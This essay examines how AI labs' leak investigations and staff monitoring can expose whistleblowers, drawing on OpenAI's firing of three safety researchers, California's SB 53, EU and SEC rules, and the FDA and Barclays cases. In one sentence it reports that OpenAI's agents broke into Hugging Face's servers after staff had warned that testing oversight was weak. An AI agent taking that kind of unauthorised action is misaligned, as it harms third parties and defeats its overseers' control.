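OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about why they were dismissed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models,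 although talking to METR was his job. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by whistleblower advocates, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

Outsiders who don't know what the employees shared cannot judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a lab has good reason to protect. Nolan also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who says California protects reports to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks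 that is probably the right line.

The phone checks raise a problem even if Bullock is right. A security officer who scrolls through a list of chats to find one with Greenblatt will also see any with the attorney general's office, which the law does protect. California's Labor Code lets employers ask for personal messages that they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation, so the search may well have been lawful. The three could presumably have refused, but people called into a meeting with security staff are unlikely to feel free to.

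OpenAI had also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 people for leaking.

### Which laws limit the looking

Most whistleblower law targets contracts that forbid people to speak and employers who punish those who do. It mostly leaves employers free to find out who spoke.

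| Law | Reports or activity it protects | Limit on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act, reported to government or inside the company | None, apart from requiring an anonymous internal channel |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of the AI Act, among other EU laws | Restricts who may learn a reporter's identity |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible securities violations, reported to the SEC | Only where it impedes a report |
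| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Suspected lawbreaking, disclosed in confidence to an official or a lawyer | None |
| National Labor Relations Act | Collective action over working conditions | Forbids surveillance of it |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI dangers and violations | None; it bars retaliation |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main law for the Californian labs. Under the text on the legal reference site FindLaw, a frontier developer may not adopt a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against one who does. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge considering a temporary order to protect her must take into account the chilling effect on other employees.

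The act defines its terms narrowly. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include theft of model weights that leads to injury or damage. Leila therefore probably qualifies if she looks after the weights, but not if she tests image generation.

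Other employees have some protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that everyone may report a breach of the act, while only covered employees may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, complained in the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators had "winnowed down" the protection to certain people in certain parts of a company.

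Large developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who reported monthly on the investigation and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with anyone the report accuses. The act doesn't say how anonymous the channel must be, so a web form on the company network might satisfy the wording even if the server logs record who opened it.

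In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reported in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), staff asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Employees could check that such a process was anonymous instead of trusting the company's word. A lab could come close to this by having an outside firm run the channel, letting staff use it from any device, and publishing how it works.

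Leila could argue that a phone-search policy "prevents" her from reporting and so breaks SB 53. That's a reasonable argument, since few people will write to the attorney general if they expect their employer to read the letter. But the provision seems aimed at gagging clauses, and a court might well decide that a policy that only discourages reports doesn't prevent them.

Staff who report to the state also need it to handle their reports safely. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the attorney general's office needs anonymous and secure channels, strong confidentiality policies and prompt replies. They cite research finding that companies improve their own reporting policies when regulators take whistleblowers seriously.

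### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In January 2026, CEB's legal overview *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* described federal proposals as stalled. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The amendment was still a proposal in late August. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

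Grassley's version would cover more than SB 53. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues also praise it for protecting both internal and external reports and for barring contracts that force disputes into private arbitration. The amendment extends the protection to contractors.

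Its remedies, like SB 53's, apply after the employer has retaliated. Congress could also weaken California's protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, that might include SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

### Europe, the SEC and labour law

European law goes further in protecting a whistleblower's identity. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. Companies with 50 or more workers must run a reporting channel that unauthorised staff can't access. Those who handle a report may not reveal who made it, or any information from which someone could deduce this, without that person's consent. Member states must penalise companies that hinder reports or breach this duty. People can also report straight to the authorities.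 Since November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office has had an encrypted tool for reporting anonymously and answering follow-up questions.

The directive protects a report once it's in the reporting channel, so it wouldn't stop a lab from noticing Leila's letter on a managed phone. The GDPR and *Bărbulescu* would protect her more there, because a lab in Paris would have to justify looking at the phone at all. The directive also lets each country decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, and it doesn't apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London.

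The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17 prohibits "any action to impede" someone from telling it about a possible securities violation. The SEC has mostly used the rule against contracts. In January 2024 JPMorgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from volunteering information to the SEC. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In summer 2024 other OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's non-disclosure agreements, and Grassley (2024) wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, that such agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators.

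In one case the SEC applied the rule to conduct much closer to surveillance. An employee of NS8, a fraud-prevention company, had raised concerns that it was misleading investors, and mentioned going to the SEC. According to the SEC's 2022 order, David Hansen, a co-founder, helped cut off the employee's access to company systems. He then used an administrator's account to get into the employee's work computer and obtained the passwords to the employee's personal email. Hansen settled for about $97,500. The case is weak support for a general ban on monitoring staff, since Hansen targeted a particular whistleblower. But a lab that goes through an employee's private accounts because it suspects she has written to the SEC would risk similar action.

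The rule covers only securities violations, but a lab may commit one by telling investors it tests every model before release when it doesn't.

Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report suspected lawbreaking. Companies that don't mention this immunity in their employment contracts lose some of the damages they could otherwise claim. But the employee may have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee had carried boxes of documents out of the office and given them to his lawyer. The court refused to dismiss the company's suit at an early stage and ordered him to return the documents. The immunity also doesn't cover reports of dangers that no law forbids.

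Labour law is the exception because it directly restricts surveillance. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. Employers may not spy on that activity or give staff the impression that they are. A manager who said "I hear you've been busy in that Signal group" could break the law even without having read any of the messages.

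The National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors, who may include many senior researchers at an AI lab. It covers concerns about working conditions, such as pay, hours and dangers to staff, so it may not cover a warning that a model could endanger the public. Enforcement also depends on who runs the National Labor Relations Board. In 2022 the board's top lawyer proposed treating intrusive electronic monitoring as a likely violation, and her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

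### What the labs promise

In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI's policy lets staff report anonymously through a hotline and forbids retaliation. Google's code of conduct offers a helpline and also forbids retaliation, but it was written for the whole company and isn't specific to AI safety.

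In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge, or to the board if the report was about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns.

It is more useful to read each lab's reporting policy alongside its monitoring policy than to compare how strongly the labs promise not to retaliate. Anthropic's employment privacy policy lets the company monitor everything on its systems, as far as the law permits. A report typed on a work laptop may therefore not be anonymous unless the company excludes the reporting channel from its logs. A lab could state in its reporting policy which records it keeps of who uses the channel, and promise not to search them.

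### The FDA's scientists

The clearest precedent for a conflict between a leak investigation and lawful reporting comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A group of FDA scientists believed that managers were pushing through medical imaging devices that exposed patients to too much radiation or missed disease. They complained inside the agency, to members of Congress and to the incoming Obama administration.

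In early 2010 a newspaper article described the dispute, and a lawyer for a device maker complained that confidential information had leaked. The FDA installed monitoring software on the scientists' government laptops. It logged their keystrokes, took frequent screenshots and copied files from their memory sticks. Several scientists used personal Gmail accounts on the laptops, so the software also captured private email. The captured material included messages to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists, and drafts of complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that protects government whistleblowers.

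The FDA also asked its parent department's inspector general to investigate the scientists. The inspector general declined in May 2010, noting that the law can protect disclosures about public safety even when they go to the press or Congress, but the monitoring continued. The New York Times reported in July 2012 that the agency had listed 21 people, including congressional officials and journalists, who it thought were working together to spread damaging information. The public could check much of this because a contractor had accidentally posted about 80,000 pages of the captured material online.

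The FDA had a real leak to investigate, and its log-in screen warned users not to expect privacy. The inspector general concluded in 2014 that the agency's concerns were reasonable, but that it should have considered beforehand whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate and how to keep it lawful. Because the software recorded everything on five people's screens, it almost certainly captured their whistleblower complaints. A lab that copied an employee's phone would also collect any complaints stored on it, even if its investigators weren't looking for whistleblowers.

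In June 2012 the Office of Special Counsel warned all federal agencies that monitoring designed to target protected disclosures is "highly problematic", and that deliberately targeting someone's submissions to the office could itself count as retaliation. But it gave much less guidance on software that picks up everything.

### The letters at Barclays

In June 2016 Barclays, the British bank, received two anonymous letters about a senior banker it had recently hired. They criticised his past conduct and questioned the role that Jes Staley, the chief executive and a former colleague of his, had played in hiring him. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the letters. Colleagues told him he shouldn't. The following month he asked again, believing he now had clearance. The team got help from a US law enforcement agency but didn't identify the author.

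The board learned of the episode early in 2017, after another employee raised a concern. In May 2018 two British regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 but kept him in his job. New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million that December.

Barclays had a whistleblowing policy, and staff rightly advised its chief executive not to try to identify the author of an anonymous letter, but he ignored both and asked a second time. Nobody retaliated against the author, so without the regulators' conduct rules for senior bankers there might have been little to punish him for. No regulator has comparable rules for the chief executives of AI labs. SB 53 lifts a lab's duty to share its quarterly reports on staff concerns with a director accused in them, but it doesn't forbid the lab from sharing them.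 It also doesn't address whether that director may ask security who raised the concern.

### Cleared staff

President Obama's directive PPD-19 of October 2012 forbids taking away someone's security clearance as a reprisal for a protected disclosure. People who think this has happened can ask their agency's inspector general to review the case, and can then take it to a panel of inspectors general from other agencies. Congress later wrote similar rules into statute and extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018. To be protected, a disclosure has to go to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general, a supervisor or a congressional intelligence committee.

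PPD-19 does not cover monitoring. In February 2014 Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress he wanted a system to monitor the electronic behaviour of people with security clearances "on the job as well as off the job". In June, Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden asked how such a system would avoid exposing whistleblowers' contacts with Congress and inspectors general. Clapper replied that if monitoring happened to pick up a protected disclosure, there was no intention to report it to the agency's leadership.

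In March 2014, the intelligence community's inspector general told Congress that the CIA, while monitoring government computers, had read emails from congressional staff to the official responsible for whistleblowers. Most of the emails concerned pending complaints. Senator Chuck Grassley got the notifications to Congress declassified in 2018.

The 2011 executive order behind activity monitoring on classified networks is stronger on paper because it bars the program from seeking to "deter, detect, or mitigate" lawful disclosures. The word "detect" is important because it rules out looking for disclosures as well as punishing them. A lab could put the same sentence in its insider-risk policy without giving up any server logs, but the CIA episode shows that it would also need a way to keep lawful disclosures out of those logs.

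### Do people stop reporting?

There is fairly good evidence that surveillance deters lawful behaviour in general, but little from workplaces. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped by about 20 per cent after Snowden's revelations in June 2013. The drop is informative because reading an encyclopedia is legal and almost nobody has been punished for it. In 2014 Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed 46 journalists, many of whom said that officials had become less willing to talk, even about unclassified matters. But the journalists were describing government surveillance backed by prosecutions, and they had a stake in the findings.

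The three researchers OpenAI dismissed wrote that the company's communications about their case had chilled its culture of open disagreement. They have an obvious stake in saying so, but they also know the company. Bhakta makes a similar complaint about Apple's policies.

It is hard to measure whether security monitoring deters staff from raising concerns, because nobody can count the reports people decided not to make. A lab could compare how many reports its anonymous channel receives before and after a leak investigation, but a fall might mean problems had become rarer. The lab would learn more from an anonymous survey by an outside firm, which could ask whether staff believe they can reach a regulator without the company finding out, and whether they know how.

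Companies can also lose money when staff don't report problems. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reporting systems at more than a thousand American companies and found that those with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The reports may not explain all of this difference, since companies that handle complaints well may also be better run.

Employees who had worried about OpenAI's security before ChatGPT came out told top leaders and the board that foreign governments could get at the company's technology, AsiaOne reports. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work separate, with strict controls. According to a letter from House Democrats that Constantin describes,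 two employees also warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. Giving such warnings is part of the insider-risk team's job. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### Safeguards

A leak investigation can turn into a search for a critic, because leaks and criticism often harm the same executives. The security team should take instructions to identify a person only from someone who can't be the subject of that person's complaint, such as an outside lawyer who answers to independent directors. The team also needs a written right to refuse the chief executive. At Barclays, one refusal didn't stop the chief executive from trying again, so a second request should go automatically to the board.

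**Leaving out protected contacts.** A lab can publish a list of addresses that its monitoring will ignore: those of the attorney general, the SEC, the EU's AI Office, labour regulators, members of Congress and the outside reporting channel. The software has to discard records of contact with them as it collects them. If it only hides the records from analysts, somebody can unhide them, and a "protected contact" tag next to Leila's name would be enough to identify her.

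Messages to lawyers are harder to protect, since there are too many lawyers to list and many use ordinary email services. If a lab copies a phone during an investigation, under the *Welles* sequence the phone owner's lawyer can remove these messages before the company sees the rest. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Virginia objected when prosecutors used a team of colleagues to sort through a law firm's seized emails, partly because the government was deciding for itself what was privileged. A lab's legal department would have the same conflict if it removed the messages.

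None of this works at rung 4 unless each disclosure form states that staff need not list contacts with regulators, lawyers, inspectors or union representatives, and that leaving them out is not a breach.

Every search of an employee's records should require a case number and a reason, and the system should log it where the security team can't edit the record. The log can also help employees in court. Someone who claims retaliation has to show that the company knew she had raised a concern, and a search of her records three days after she sent a letter about it is good evidence that it did. Some searches should trigger an alert automatically, such as a request for everyone who contacted a particular regulator, because an investigation of stolen weights doesn't need to start there.

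Logs don't help if nobody reads them, as Google found with Ding's uploads. Each quarter, an outside auditor could sample searches, ask investigators to justify them, and tell all staff how many searches there were and how many broke the rules. The auditor should also test the exclusions by sending a dummy message to a regulator from a monitored device and checking whether it appears in the monitoring records. The weakness is that the lab pays the auditor. A regulator could appoint one instead, but SB 53 doesn't currently provide for that.

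These measures cost little compared with the programs they would restrain, and they reduce the risk of exposure but don't remove it. The lab will still log who opened which files, because it needs those records to protect the weights. If only six people knew about the skipped test, an exclusion list will do little to hide Leila, and she will have to rely on the laws against retaliation.

### A spy with the same cover

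Security teams reasonably object that a foreign agent can also use disappearing messages, hire a lawyer and talk about safety. RAND warned that a recruiter might pose as a campaigner for openness, so an employee who thinks she is helping an outside safety group may be handing secrets to an intelligence service. If some contacts are off limits to investigators, spies will learn to imitate them. A thief who expects to be caught might complain to the attorney general so that any dismissal looks like retaliation.

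Whether staff can raise concerns unobserved depends on what the lab agrees not to look at. Exempting anyone who claims to be a whistleblower from monitoring would help spies, who could make the same claim. Exempting only messages to named government offices is much less risky, because a spy gains little by sending stolen secrets to the California attorney general. Such an office could be hacked, as the Office of Personnel Management was, so employees have reason to describe a problem without attaching technical documents unless the office asks for them.

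Filing a complaint as a tactic would do little to protect an employee who stole model weights. Under SB 53, the lab can still dismiss her if it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the complaint. A court's temporary order also doesn't stop the lab from disciplining her for conduct unrelated to the complaint. Server records of her copying the weights would provide the evidence SB 53 requires and show unrelated conduct.

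Private safety groups such as METR and Redwood Research remain the difficult case because they aren't on any list of regulators, the law doesn't generally protect disclosures to them, and a lab can fairly insist on approving what they receive. But a lab can't sensibly treat contact with them as suspicious while also inviting them in. Nolan reports that OpenAI had given both groups access for six days after the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak was its technical contact. A written list of what each researcher may share with each group, and an approved channel that records what they share, would have settled whether he broke the rules without anyone opening his phone.

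Disappearing messages are also poor evidence of spying. Signal lets people turn them on for every new chat, and researchers who discuss security for a living are more likely than most to do so. If half of a lab's safety staff use them, an investigator learns almost nothing from finding them on one person's phone.

Some investigations will need the excluded records anyway. If the logs show that Leila copied part of the weights on the evening she wrote to the attorney general, investigators have a reason to examine everything she sent that night. They could then ask a judge for an order, as xAI did with Li. An outside examiner could check whether the letter contained any weights without telling the lab what else it said.
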